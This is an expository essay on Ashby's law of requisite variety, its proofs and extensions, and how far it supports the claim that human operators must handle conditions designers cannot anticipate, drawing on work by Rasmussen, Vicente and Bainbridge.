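# Requisite variety and the limits of anticipating operating conditions in design

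## What Ashby's law says and how it is proved

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping an outcome within acceptable limits while the surroundings change. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated and proved it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. Roughly, a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough distinct responses for the distinct disturbances it meets.

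Safety researchers have used this theorem to argue that a system will lack a suitable response to some operating conditions, and that people will have to supply one. They reason that designers choose the system's responses in advance, while conditions vary more than any list designers can draw up. How much of this argument follows from Ashby's law, and how much from further assumptions about the world, depends on exactly what the law rules out.

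*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) uses driving a car, an everyday case of regulation, to restate Ashby's law before extending it to quantum physics. When a person suddenly crosses in front of the car, the driver can keep everyone safe by braking, but will run the person over by doing nothing. Then it starts to rain, and the driver also needs the wipers.

The pedestrian and the rain are *disturbances*. A disturbance is anything that would push an outcome out of its acceptable range if the regulator did nothing. The *regulator* is whatever chooses responses to keep outcomes acceptable, and it can be a device, a program, a person or a team. A *controller* is a regulator that somebody designed. Braking and switching on the wipers are *responses*. A disturbance and a response together produce an *outcome*. The *acceptable set* contains the outcomes that count as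 success, for example all those in which the car has hit nothing.

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. Repeats don't count, so the list a, a, b, c, a, c, b, b has a variety of three, or about 1.58 bits. *Requisite variety* is the least variety of response that can keep outcomes within a given range despite given disturbances.

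Ashby judges a regulator by how little of the disturbance gets past it. Someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like outside. If the room gets hot whenever the day does, the air-conditioner is failing. A good regulator keeps variety in the disturbances from reaching the outcomes that matter, and the law limits how much of that variety a given regulator can block.

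### The game

Ashby proves the law with a game. Two players, D and R, have in front of them a table that both can see. D moves first and picks a row. R sees which row D has picked, and then picks a column. The letter where the row and the column cross is the outcome. Ashby's opening example has three rows and three columns:

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
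| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R's target is the outcome a. If R responds to 1 with β, to 2 with α and to 3 with γ, the outcome is a every time. R could hold the outcome at b or c just as easily.

D stands for the disturbance and R for the regulator. The table stands for what Ashby calls "the hard external world": the physics, the geography and the equipment that the regulator has to take as given. The rules are generous to R, who always knows exactly what D has done, always has time to answer and never picks a column by mistake. Whatever R cannot do under these rules, a regulator that plays the same game half-blind or too late cannot do either. (Feedback, which lets a regulator correct itself after seeing a result, changes the game, and so does constraint, meaning regularities that leave fewer real disturbances than a first count suggests.)

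Ashby's next table, which has five rows and four columns, is less favorable to R. The letter a appears in every row, so R can always get it. The letter b is missing from two rows, so D can prevent it by picking either one. The letter c appears nowhere, so R can never get it. R has four moves in all three cases, so the difference comes only from which outcomes those moves lead to.

A single row can also stand for a complicated situation. Ashby gives the example of a railway signalman with several trains approaching at once. The disturbance is the whole pattern of arrivals, the response is a whole pattern of signals and points, and the conditions for an acceptable outcome include "no collision". Varieties multiply when situations combine. Ten dangers, each either present or absent, make 1,024 rows. Ten independent switches make 1,024 columns, so a regulator's variety can be far greater than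 its number of parts.

### The bound and its proof

Some tables are so easy that R can win by playing the same column every time. Ashby excludes them by requiring that no outcome appear twice in the same column. For the driver, this would mean that nothing in the car or the road absorbs the differences between disturbances, so as long as the driver keeps doing one thing, each disturbance leads to a different result.

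Under that condition, if the table has r rows and c columns, R cannot bring the number of different outcomes below r/c.

The proof works by counting the rows that can end in the same outcome. R's strategy assigns one column to each row. No column contains an outcome more than once, so each column can supply at most one row that ends in a given outcome, and the c columns together can supply at most c. Since all r rows must end in some outcome, the strategy must produce at least r/c different outcomes, rounded up if r/c is not a whole number.

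Ashby reaches the same conclusion by going through the table row by row. To keep getting k, R must choose a new column for each row, because no column contains k twice. After c rows, R has used every column, so the next row must produce a second outcome.

His worked example has nine rows and three columns. The last column here adds the best that R can do:

| D's move | α | β | γ | Best reply and outcome |
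|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ, giving k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α, giving k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β, giving k |
| 4 | b | b | b | any, giving b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α, giving c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α, giving h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α, giving j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ, giving j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ, giving h |

Dividing nine rows by three columns gives a lower bound of three outcomes, but R cannot reach it in this table. Row 1 contains only f and k, row 4 only b, row 5 only c and q, row 6 only h and m, and row 7 only j and d. No two of these rows share a letter, so they must produce five different outcomes whatever R does. R can keep the total across all nine rows to five, as the last column of the table shows.

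Ashby states the bound as the least variety possible in the most favourable case, and he does not comment on the gap between three and five. The gap matters to anyone who wants to use the law. A designer who sets a target of r/c or fewer outcomes can work out how many responses are necessary, but not whether that many will be enough, because a regulator with plenty of responses may still fail if they are the wrong ones.

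With logarithms the bound becomes a subtraction. Write V_D for the variety of the disturbances, V_R for that of the responses and V_O for that of the outcomes, all in bits. Then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

In the nine-row table, V_D is about 3.170 bits and V_R about 1.585, so at least 1.585 bits of variety must remain in the outcomes, which is three outcomes again. The best strategy the table actually allows leaves five outcomes, or about 2.32 bits. If R has only one response, V_R is zero and all the variety of the disturbance reaches the outcomes. Each doubling of the number of responses removes at most one bit. To hold the outcome at a single value, R needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances, which is the basis for Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety.

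Ashby concedes that the law is hardly worth stating in simple cases. A press photographer who must photograph twenty subjects, all different in exposure and distance, obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He expects the law to be useful in very large systems, where the answer is not so intuitively obvious.

### When the world absorbs some of the disturbance

The slogan claims more than the theorem once the no-repeat condition goes. Ashby himself relaxes it. Suppose that an outcome may appear up to k times in a column (k is now a number). Each column can then supply k rows for the same outcome, the c columns together can supply kc, and the bound falls to r/(kc). In bits:

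V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K, where K = log₂ k.

K measures buffering, the variety that disappears without any change of response. Ashby's example of pure buffering is the tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blows and bites to the same negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. His example of the opposite is a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust with a different movement. Most regulators do some of both, as a car does with its bumpers and brakes.

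The table with five rows and four columns shows how much buffering can reduce the number of responses R needs. Column γ contains the letter a in four of the five rows, so R can hold the outcome at a with only two responses, playing γ against those four disturbances and β against the fifth.

People often cite the law in a stronger form, which says that a control system must have at least as much variety as the perturbations it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn argue in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, that this form leaves out K and does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It copes with a complex environment full of different threats and opportunities by only increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. So an argument that a controller must fail because the world has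 more states than it does also has to account for K.

### Counting what each response can cope with

Another limitation is that the bound concerns how many different outcomes occur, not whether they are good. A heater stuck at full power may hold a room at a constant but unbearable temperature. Ashby requires a thermostat to keep the temperature within close limits, and those limits must be the desired ones. Girolami and colleagues raise the same worry about measuring control only by the reduction of uncertainty, since such a measure cannot distinguish one definite final state from another.

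The remedy is to count against the acceptable set directly. For each response, list the disturbances that it can cope with, meaning those for which the outcome lands in the acceptable set. Suppose that no response copes with more than m disturbances. Then n responses together cope with at most nm. If they are to cover all r disturbances, nm must be at least r, and so

n ≥ r/m.

This covering form needs no condition about repeats within a column. Buffering and a broad acceptable set both raise m, because they let one response work in more situations. In the photographer example, m is one. If a system has to handle 1,000 conditions and no response copes with more than 50 of them, it needs at least 20 responses. A long list of conditions therefore does not by itself require a long list of responses.

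In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits two guests, gin one and whisky none. Since m is two and r is three, the butler needs at least two of his bottles, and sherry and gin are enough.

Here too, meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient. Twenty responses that cover 50 conditions each will cover 1,000 only if no two of them overlap. If every response covers the same ten easy conditions, each adds only 40 of its own, so twenty responses cover 810 conditions and the system needs 25 to cover all 1,000. If no available response covers a particular condition, adding more of them will not help. The disturbances that a designed controller's responses fail to cover are its *residual variety*, which is 190 conditions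 in the example with twenty overlapping responses.

### The proof with entropies

Counting treats every disturbance alike, however rare. Ashby therefore gives a second proof, which he marks as optional at first reading, for disturbances that arrive continually and with different frequencies. It uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in his mathematical theory of communication. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X in bits. It equals the logarithm of the number of states when all are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. (Ashby writes it H_Y(X).)

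Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. The no-repeat condition now becomes the requirement that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

A table with no repeated outcomes within any column meets this requirement, because each outcome in a column appears in exactly one row. The proof then takes four steps.

1. The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever of them one learns first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
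2. By the requirement, H(D|R) is no larger than H(E|R). Putting the larger quantity in its place gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty about R and E, and this never exceeds the sum of their separate uncertainties, H(R) + H(E).
4. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and moving H(R) across gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

(Anyone who checks this against the 1999 online edition of the book will find a misprint in the last line, with H(E|D) where H(R|D) belongs. The same edition prints "log V_R" in the buffered formula, although V_R is a logarithm already.)

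If each disturbance always gets the same response, H(R|D) is zero and the lower bound on H(E) falls to H(D) − H(R), which matches the table result. Buffering subtracts a further K from the bound, because if a known response and a known outcome leave at most k possible disturbances, H(D|R) can exceed H(E|R) by at most log₂ k.

The entropy version adds the term H(R|D), which measures how much of the regulator's activity is unrelated to the disturbance. Girolami and colleagues point out that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, the amount that one reveals about the other, and that only this amount reduces the uncertainty of the outcome. A large repertoire therefore helps only to the extent that the regulator can match its responses to the disturbances. Suppose there are four equally likely disturbances, which amount to two bits of variety. A regulator that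 picks among four responses at random also has two bits of variety, but it does not lower the minimum uncertainty of the outcome. A regulator that can tell only whether the disturbance belongs to the first pair or the second lowers that minimum by at most one bit, however many responses it has.

The entropy version gives little weight to rare disturbances, which is a problem for safety. A disturbance with a probability of one in a million adds a full row to Ashby's table, but only about 0.00002 bits to H(D). A regulator can therefore come very close to the entropy bound and still have no response to a rare but fatal disturbance. Girolami and colleagues add that Shannon's entropy suits long runs of independent repetitions. For single events, and for runs in which one event depends on another, they use the number of states instead.

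### Regulators as channels

Ashby arrived at his law through biology and only then noticed that it was closely related to Shannon's tenth theorem, from communication engineering. He set out the connection in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, which was reprinted in a 1991 collection. The theorem concerns a message partly corrupted by noise and a second channel that carries corrections to the receiver. According to the original statement, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, a suitable code can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if and only if the correction channel can carry at least as much information per second as the receiver is missing.

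The 1956 book includes an example calculation of the missing information. A source sends zeros and ones equally often, one bit per symbol, and noise flips one symbol in a hundred. The receiver is missing about 0.081 bits per symbol, so a correction channel has to carry at least that much.

Ashby matches the two theorems term by term. Shannon's noise corresponds to the disturbance, and his correction channel corresponds to the regulator. Because a regulator tries to keep the outcome constant, the message is always "no change" and has zero entropy.

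Ashby's law closely matches Shannon's theorem, but only half of it. Shannon also proves that success is possible with enough capacity, which depends on the engineer being free to choose a code. Ashby's regulator has to work with a fixed table. In the nine-row example, the bound permits a reduction to three outcomes, but the best the regulator can achieve is five, so Ashby's law has no corresponding positive result.

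The claim that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication does carry over. To act on a disturbance, R must take in information about it and turn that information into action, so the stage with the lowest capacity sets the limit. Ashby illustrates this with an exercise about a general who faces an army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, which makes ten million in all. The general receives intelligence through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter. That is 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of what complete regulation would require. Even with perfect intelligence, he could not regulate completely, because he dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day.

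The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the word "complete". It assumes that every one of those ten million bits affects the outcome the general cares about. If most of the enemy's manoeuvres need the same reply, or none, the real requirement may be a small fraction of that figure.

Ashby insists that the law "owes nothing to experiment". He means that it is a statement about which arrangements of letters can exist in a rectangular table, like the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, so no new circuit or material will overturn it. He is right, but for the same reason the theorem contains little. We can fill in the table for a real system only by observing which disturbances occur, which responses are available, and what outcome each pair produces.

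Ashby's application of the law to Hitler shows the difference between the theorem and a claim that applies it. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany. Ashby writes that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation was exactly one man-power, and adds that the future must test whether this is true. The claim needs testing, unlike the theorem, because it depends on assumptions about how much one man can take in and pass on, and about whether the people around him count as part of the regulator.

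## What must be added before the law says anything about design

The law of requisite variety holds for a given set of responses and a given set of disturbances, however varied real surroundings may be. It also does not involve anticipation. The proof is the same whether somebody wrote down the regulator's responses years earlier or the regulator devised them on the spot, so the same bound applies to a controller with a fixed program and a person who improvises.

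Ashby does give one example in which somebody plans everything ahead. The director of an observatory wants to be ready for a supernova, an event unlikely to happen twice in one director's lifetime. It may appear in any part of the sky, by day or by night, and its spectrum will affect which plates and filters the astronomers need. So the director draws up a table of the uncertainties, the resources and the outcomes, and checks whether every row includes a good photograph. The director can use the law to help with that check, but not to find out whether any rows are missing, and the argument about design depends on missing rows.

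### Four added premises

To get from the law to the conclusion that people must handle what a designed controller cannot, the argument needs four premises.

1. The conditions that matter exceed the controller's responses, so that for some of them it has no response with an acceptable outcome.
2. Designers cannot list these conditions in advance, or set bounds on them that would do instead of a list.
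3. Nobody can remove the surplus at an acceptable cost by limiting where the system operates or by relaxing the standard of success.
4. Another regulator, which in practice means people, can handle the surplus.

Only the claim that conditions exceed the controller's responses has much to do with requisite variety. Establishing it requires evidence from operation or tests in which the controller had no adequate response. A long list of conditions is not enough, because one response may cope with thousands of them. Cases where the controller had an adequate response but chose wrongly or too late do not support the claim either, because more responses would not have prevented those failures.

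The claim about listing and bounding concerns what the designers know, which is separate from what the controller can handle. Designers may know about a condition and leave it uncovered because a response would cost too much, and the controller may cope with a condition that nobody thought of. Testing this premise requires comparing what the designers wrote down beforehand with what happened in operation, for long enough to see whether new kinds of trouble stop appearing. The option of a bound matters because it can remove the need for a list. For example, an engineer who designs a bridge for any wind up to a stated speed does not need to list the winds.

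Judging whether limits or lower standards are worthwhile requires comparing the losses from keeping a vehicle off snowy roads, or letting it arrive late, with the harm from the failures that remain and the expense of keeping people ready to step in. That comparison requires figures and a judgment about who should bear which risks.

The premise about people needs evidence of how they handle the surplus itself, with the time, information and controls they would really have. A good record in ordinary conditions is not enough. The argument also has a logical problem, because the law applies to people too. If a person can manage the surplus, it requires no more variety than a person can supply, and the law does not rule out a machine supplying as much. The argument therefore needs another difference between people and designed controllers. The usual candidate is adaptive capacity, the ability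 to produce suitable responses that nobody prepared in advance, but the law implies nothing about who has it.

Without the premise about people, the argument shows only that some failures will happen. Ashby writes that an organism that cannot regulate perishes, which he calls "an extremely common outcome".

### Ashby's ways out

The later chapters of Ashby's book give several reasons to doubt that the surplus is as large as it looks. In Chapter 13, Ashby argues that very large systems, such as an economy or a sick brain, are usually hard to regulate because their disturbances are so varied, not because of size itself. Each extra part adds uncertainty about its starting state and may let in further disturbances from outside. A regulator with fixed capacity then has to choose where to use it. An ecologist may decide to control outbreaks of an infection rather than its spread, and a psychotherapist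 may have to decide which symptoms to neglect.

He gives three ways in which regulation that looks impossible may become possible. The first is to accept a wider range of outcomes, which he calls a "somewhat trivial solution", and the second is to enlarge the regulator. He spends little time on either. The third is to discover a constraint, meaning a regularity in the disturbances. He writes that this is "the would-be regulator's only hope" if the regulator's capacity is fixed and standards cannot drop.

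Constraints are common, and they reduce variety below what the separate parts would allow. Three lamps that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but British traffic lights use only four. Four loose chair legs have 24 degrees of freedom between them, but only six once they are joined into a chair. Ashby counts every law of nature as a constraint because it rules out conceivable events. Multiplying the kinds of weather by the kinds of road, traffic and light is therefore likely to overestimate the variety of driving conditions. Designers can also impose constraints, for instance by fencing a railway line, although Ashby writes mainly about discovering them.

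His main example is repetition. In any minute, a thermostatically controlled water bath may meet one of three disturbances: a cooling draught, warming sunshine, or a cold object put into the water. Over a long period it might meet 400 of them. If they can come in any order, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, and full regulation requires as many sequences of responses. Nobody has to prepare these one by one, because a machine with three responses, one for each kind of disturbance, produces the right sequence every time. The person responsible for the bath can regulate it by hand or build that machine once and leave it to run.

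As long as a system can deal with events one at a time, how much its designer has to prepare depends mainly on the number of kinds of event and little on the number of possible histories. If the right response to a draught depended on everything that had happened in the previous hour, three rules would no longer be enough.

Repetition also complicates the standard of success. Ashby compares holding three lottery tickets with standing trial for murder three times. One win and two losses is a good result in the lottery, but one acquittal and two convictions is not a good result in court. When each disturbance threatens death, the long-run result is good only if every outcome is good. A controller that handles each event correctly with probability 0.999 has only about a 67 percent chance of getting through 400 independent events without a failure.

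Ashby thinks that disturbances which never repeat are uncommon, and says that it is hard to find a regulation that acts only once. He offers no figures. The design argument is mostly about these uncommon cases, and on them the constraint of repetition gives no help unless the new event turns out to be of an old kind. (Learning from examples is one way to find out which events are of the same kind.)

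### Feedback and causes nobody listed

In the game, R acts on a disturbance before it has done any harm, like a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat strikes. Many regulators cannot act this early. The water bath's thermostat cannot detect somebody approaching with a cold flask, so it turns up the heat only once the water begins to cool. This is *feedback*, in which the regulator responds to the error in the outcome, whatever caused it.

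In design, this insensitivity to causes is an advantage. A cold flask and a draught from an open door both lower the temperature at the thermostat, and the same rule corrects for both, so the designer need not have thought of flasks. In a similar example from Ashby, the body responds to a long shortage of oxygen by making more red blood cells, whether the cause is heart disease or life at high altitude. A long list of causes that designers never considered is therefore weak evidence that their controller will fail.

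A thermostat can still fail to keep a house warm in a blizzard, whether or not anyone foresaw the blizzard. Suppose a house loses 150 watts for each degree Celsius it is warmer than the outside air, and its heater supplies at most 3,000 watts. The heater can then keep the house at most 20 degrees warmer than outside. When it is 0°C outside, the house stays at 20°C. In a blizzard at −15°C, it settles at 5°C with the heater at full power. The thermostat has detected the error but has no further response, so this row of Ashby's table contains no acceptable outcome.

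Feedback changes what designers need to know. If they know how cold it gets and how fast the house loses heat, they can choose a large enough heater without listing everything that might cool the house. The premise that designers cannot list conditions is therefore not enough for the argument, which also requires that they cannot bound the size and speed of the errors.

However, regulation by error can never be perfect. The regulator gets information about the disturbance only through the outcome, so the better it holds the outcome constant, the less information it receives. Ashby concludes that the regulator's success "can at best be partial". Regulation by error works in practice because many variables change gradually. A land animal passes through many stages of thirst before it dies, so a small error early on gives it the information to prevent a large one. A car that detected a pedestrian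 only on impact would get feedback too late to prevent the collision. Feedback also fails when an unforeseen event interferes with the measurement. If the thermometer slips out of the bath into cold air, the thermostat will keep heating water that is already hot.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to regulation that acts on the cause. They use a cow to show the two working together. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The brain centre acts only as a reserve. If the blood cools for a reason the skin cannot detect, however, the cow depends on that reserve, so a designer who worries about unlisted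 causes has good reason to keep regulation by error as well.

### How much observation can add

There is also a limit on how much a controller can gain from observing the system. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared open-loop controllers, which act without observing the state of the system, with closed-loop controllers, which measure the state and choose their action accordingly. A hand brake is open-loop. Let X be the state of the system before the action, X′ the state after it, and C the controller's choice. The reduction in uncertainty is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), in bits. Then

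ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_open is the largest reduction any action can achieve without observation. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller's choice, so each bit the controller learns about the state and uses can improve on open-loop control by at most one bit.

Their example is a system that is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or switch it. If both states are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty. Whichever action the controller takes without looking, the system still ends at 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that looks can leave a 0 alone and switch a 1, so that the system always ends at 0. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gathers only about 0.53 bits, and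 the same strategy removes exactly that much uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd add that the controller would not need the information if one of its actions forced both states to 0. Such an action does the same job as the buffering in Ashby's law.

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* derives the bound by treating a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones, each acting on the states still possible after a particular measurement. On average, the measurement removes I(X;C) bits of uncertainty, and the chosen action can then remove at most ΔH_open more. An observer who does not know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the final state as one who does, so the total reduction cannot exceed the sum of these two amounts. The derivation requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction open-loop control can achieve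 across all starting distributions, because the measurement changes the distribution on which the action works.

In an unstable system, the controller needs some of this information just to keep the state within the same range. For example, if every available action doubles the distance between nearby states at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step for this purpose.

The results so far cover a single measurement followed by a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the version for many steps as "very weak". It guarantees only that, for some strategy, the improvement over open-loop control is no greater than the sum of the information gathered at each step. Other strategies may exceed that sum because it leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the current action. Adding up the one-step bounds therefore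 doesn't show how much a driver gains from observation over a whole journey. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous limit for repeated feedback, but it concerns the physical entropy of a system.

The bound also doesn't guarantee success. During the blizzard, the thermostat has all the information it could use, but the house is still cold. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for controlling a system.

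### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem does not show that designers must be able to model the operating conditions to build a good regulator. The title of their paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," suggests this much stronger demand.

Conant and Ashby consider a set S of events in the system, a set R of events in the regulator, and the outcome that each pair produces. For an airport, S might include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R might include the events in the control tower. The events in S have fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each event in R for each event in S. An *optimal* regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

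Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes answers an event s with one reply and sometimes with another, and that the two replies lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one reply to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every reply an optimal regulator gives to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can keep one reply and drop the rest without loss. Doing this for every event leaves each event in S with exactly one reply in R. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's events.

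This is much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby write in the abstract that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which would ordinarily mean a one-to-one correspondence. They prove only that a function exists, and a function can discard nearly all the distinctions among its inputs. In Ashby's five-row table, the two-response strategy that holds the outcome at a is a "model" in this sense, although it only separates one disturbance from the other four. If a single response gave the same outcome in every row, a regulator that always made that response would also qualify.

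The paper itself contains other qualifications. Some optimal regulators are not models, although Conant and Ashby consider them unnecessarily complex. They also admit that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that almost any claim of isomorphism can be made true by choosing a suitable one. Since success here means low entropy in the outcomes, a regulator that always produces the same bad outcome counts as optimal. A lookup table filled in by trial and error satisfies the theorem as well as an explicit theory of the system does, so the theorem does not require the designer to have understood or foreseen anything.

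One assumption in the proof does bear on design. The best function is best only for given probabilities of the events in S. Conant and Ashby note that if these probabilities change slowly, the function has to change with them. A fixed controller may therefore stop being the best one when its surroundings change. Again, only observation can show how much real surroundings change after the design is finished.

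### Triviality and the choice of states

Ashby answers the possible complaint that the law is trivial, a fact about rectangular tables with little bearing on regulation. Part of his reply is the second proof, which uses entropies and shows that the result does not depend on the table. He also compares the law with earlier results about limits, such as Ronald Fisher's in statistics. Before Fisher, people assumed that a cleverer statistician could always get more information out of the same data. Fisher showed that there was a maximum, and after that the sensible aim was to get close to it. Ashby wants would-be regulators to think the same way.

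One of Ashby's exercises supports the law better than this comparison does. The bridge of a ship can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room at most once every five seconds, and can set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. Together these controls carry about 6.3 bits per second, which experience shows is normally enough for full regulation. Gusts, traffic and shoals therefore do not normally require a greater variety of responses than that, however complicated the sea may look. The same calculation applies to any task that people already do safely with a few controls, and it limits how far the variety of conditions that matter can exceed the variety of responses available to a machine with the same controls.

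So the law is useful, but the complaint still counts against the design argument, because none of the four premises follows from the law.

The other complaint is that variety depends on the observer, which Ashby accepts. A semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions, can show 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. It therefore seems that anyone can make the conditions outnumber the responses by describing the conditions more finely, for example by treating every millimetre of rainfall as a new one.

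Counting against the acceptable set removes most of this freedom. The earlier system needs at least 20 responses for 1,000 conditions because no response copes with more than 50. Dividing every condition into ten finer ones gives 10,000 conditions, but if each response still works throughout the conditions it worked for before, the limit per response rises to 500 and the system still needs at least 20. A finer description changes the answer only when it reveals a real difference that the coarser one hid, where a response works for some parts of an original condition and fails for others.

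How finely the regulator can distinguish states also matters in practice. Ashby describes a railway signalman in fog who has the same signals and points as on a clear day. He knows that the fog has arrived, but he has trouble finding out where the trains are, so he cannot tell which situation he is in.

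## The view that designs are always incomplete and people supply the rest

The researchers who first argued that operators must supply what designers leave out were studying accidents, and their argument depended little on Ashby's work. In the 1960s, engineers at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began to analyse the reliability of equipment and instruments, mainly in nuclear power plants. They found that they could not judge a plant's safety without studying its operators too. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) describe this history in *Ecological Interface Design*. Jens Rasmussen led much of the Risø work, and Kim Vicente, an engineer, later worked with him to turn it into a method for designing control-room displays.

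The Risø researchers drew on reviews of 29 nuclear cases with major consequences for plant or staff, and of 100 air transport accidents. Operators made the errors that led to these accidents when they met unfamiliar situations that designers had not, or could not have, anticipated. In normal conditions, trained operators could often make up for a badly designed control panel.

The design argument is weaker if designers merely "had not" anticipated these situations, rather than "could not have", because more thorough designers might then remove the problem. The operators also failed in these cases, which weakens the cases as evidence that people can handle conditions the design does not cover. Accident reviews leave out unanticipated events that operators handled well, so they cannot show how often people succeed. They do show that designers missed conditions that mattered, and the Risø researchers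 concluded that operators needed much better support.

### The operator as the designer's representative

Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, describe designers, operators and an automatic system as jointly controlling an industrial plant. The designers still take part after they have left, through the decisions they built into the automatic system and the operators' training. Since designers cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, they need "a representative on site" who can take over competently. Rasmussen and Goodstein call the operators' task "a completion of the system design" for the particular, perhaps infrequent, situation they face.

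They conclude that designers should share their own models of the plant with operators, rather than keep trying to make preplanned responses more complete at the expense of operators' initiative. Operators particularly need to know the reasons behind the design. For example, an operator considering overriding an interlock (a device that prevents an action in certain conditions) in an emergency has to know why the designer put it there. Control rooms seldom have this information. Companies that ask their suppliers for it may have to find the minutes of old project meetings, because the engineer who knew has moved to another job.

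Rasmussen and Goodstein want the designer to automate protection when there is too little time for operators to react, or when the consequences are too serious to leave to them. The designer analyses a representative set of scenarios, finds measurable signs that identify them, and chooses a reliable sequence of actions, such as a safety shutdown. One shutdown can cover many causes, including some that nobody has listed individually. But designers are seldom completely confident in this protection. They usually tell operators to check that it has worked and to intervene if it hasn't, which operators can do well only if they know what the designers knew.

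The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made a related point in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think operators are unreliable try to automate their work, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The fact that operators are left with these tasks is no evidence that they do them well. Automation may even make them worse at the tasks, since operators who seldom control the plant by hand lose practice. Bainbridge explains why operators are left to handle the residual variety, but whether they can handle it has to be measured.

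### Events that nobody anticipated

Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are to operators and to designers. *Familiar* events happen often, and operators have the skills to deal with them. *Unfamiliar but anticipated* events are rare, but designers have thought of them and provided a procedure, an automatic controller or some other help. *Unanticipated* events are new to both operators and designers, so operators have to improvise.

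They argue that designers cannot eliminate unanticipated events, and cite the task force that drew lessons from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Designers base a plant's safety on a set of "design basis events", which are representative classes of scenario that they judge likely and severe enough to consider. Since the set is not exhaustive, designers may always have overlooked something dangerous.

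The argument shows that the list is incomplete, which is not enough to support the design argument. Each listed event stands for a whole class, so the response to it may also work for an event that nobody anticipated, leaving that event harmless. Vicente and Rasmussen classify events by who foresaw them, so their scheme bears directly on the claim that designers cannot list conditions in advance, but only indirectly on the claim that conditions exceed the controller's responses.

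The classification led Vicente and Rasmussen to criticize how control rooms are usually designed. Designers usually choose a set of events and work out what information an operator needs to diagnose each one, which makes no provision for events outside the set. Vicente and Rasmussen propose displaying the relationships that hold whenever the plant is working properly, because a fault breaks at least one of them whether or not anyone foresaw it.

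Suppose that 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 8 flow out. The tank should gain 2 litres a minute. If it is losing 1 instead, then either 3 litres a minute are leaving by a route the instruments do not measure, or one of the instruments is wrong. An operator who can see the inflow, the outflow and the change in level together will notice the discrepancy without a warning light for that particular leak.

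To find a response, the operator can use what Rasmussen called the abstraction hierarchy, a description of the same plant at several levels. In process control there are five:

1. the purposes of the plant;
2. the flows of mass, energy, information or value that achieve them;
3. general functions such as cooling;
4. the workings of individual components;
5. the components' appearance and location.

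Moving up a level shows why something is there, and moving down shows how it does its job. One purpose can often be served in several ways, and one piece of equipment can serve several purposes. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe how an operator would use these levels in a major disturbance. The operator first looks at the overall consequences and decides whether to put the plant in a safer state, then considers whether other equipment could take over the lost function, and normally looks for the root cause last.

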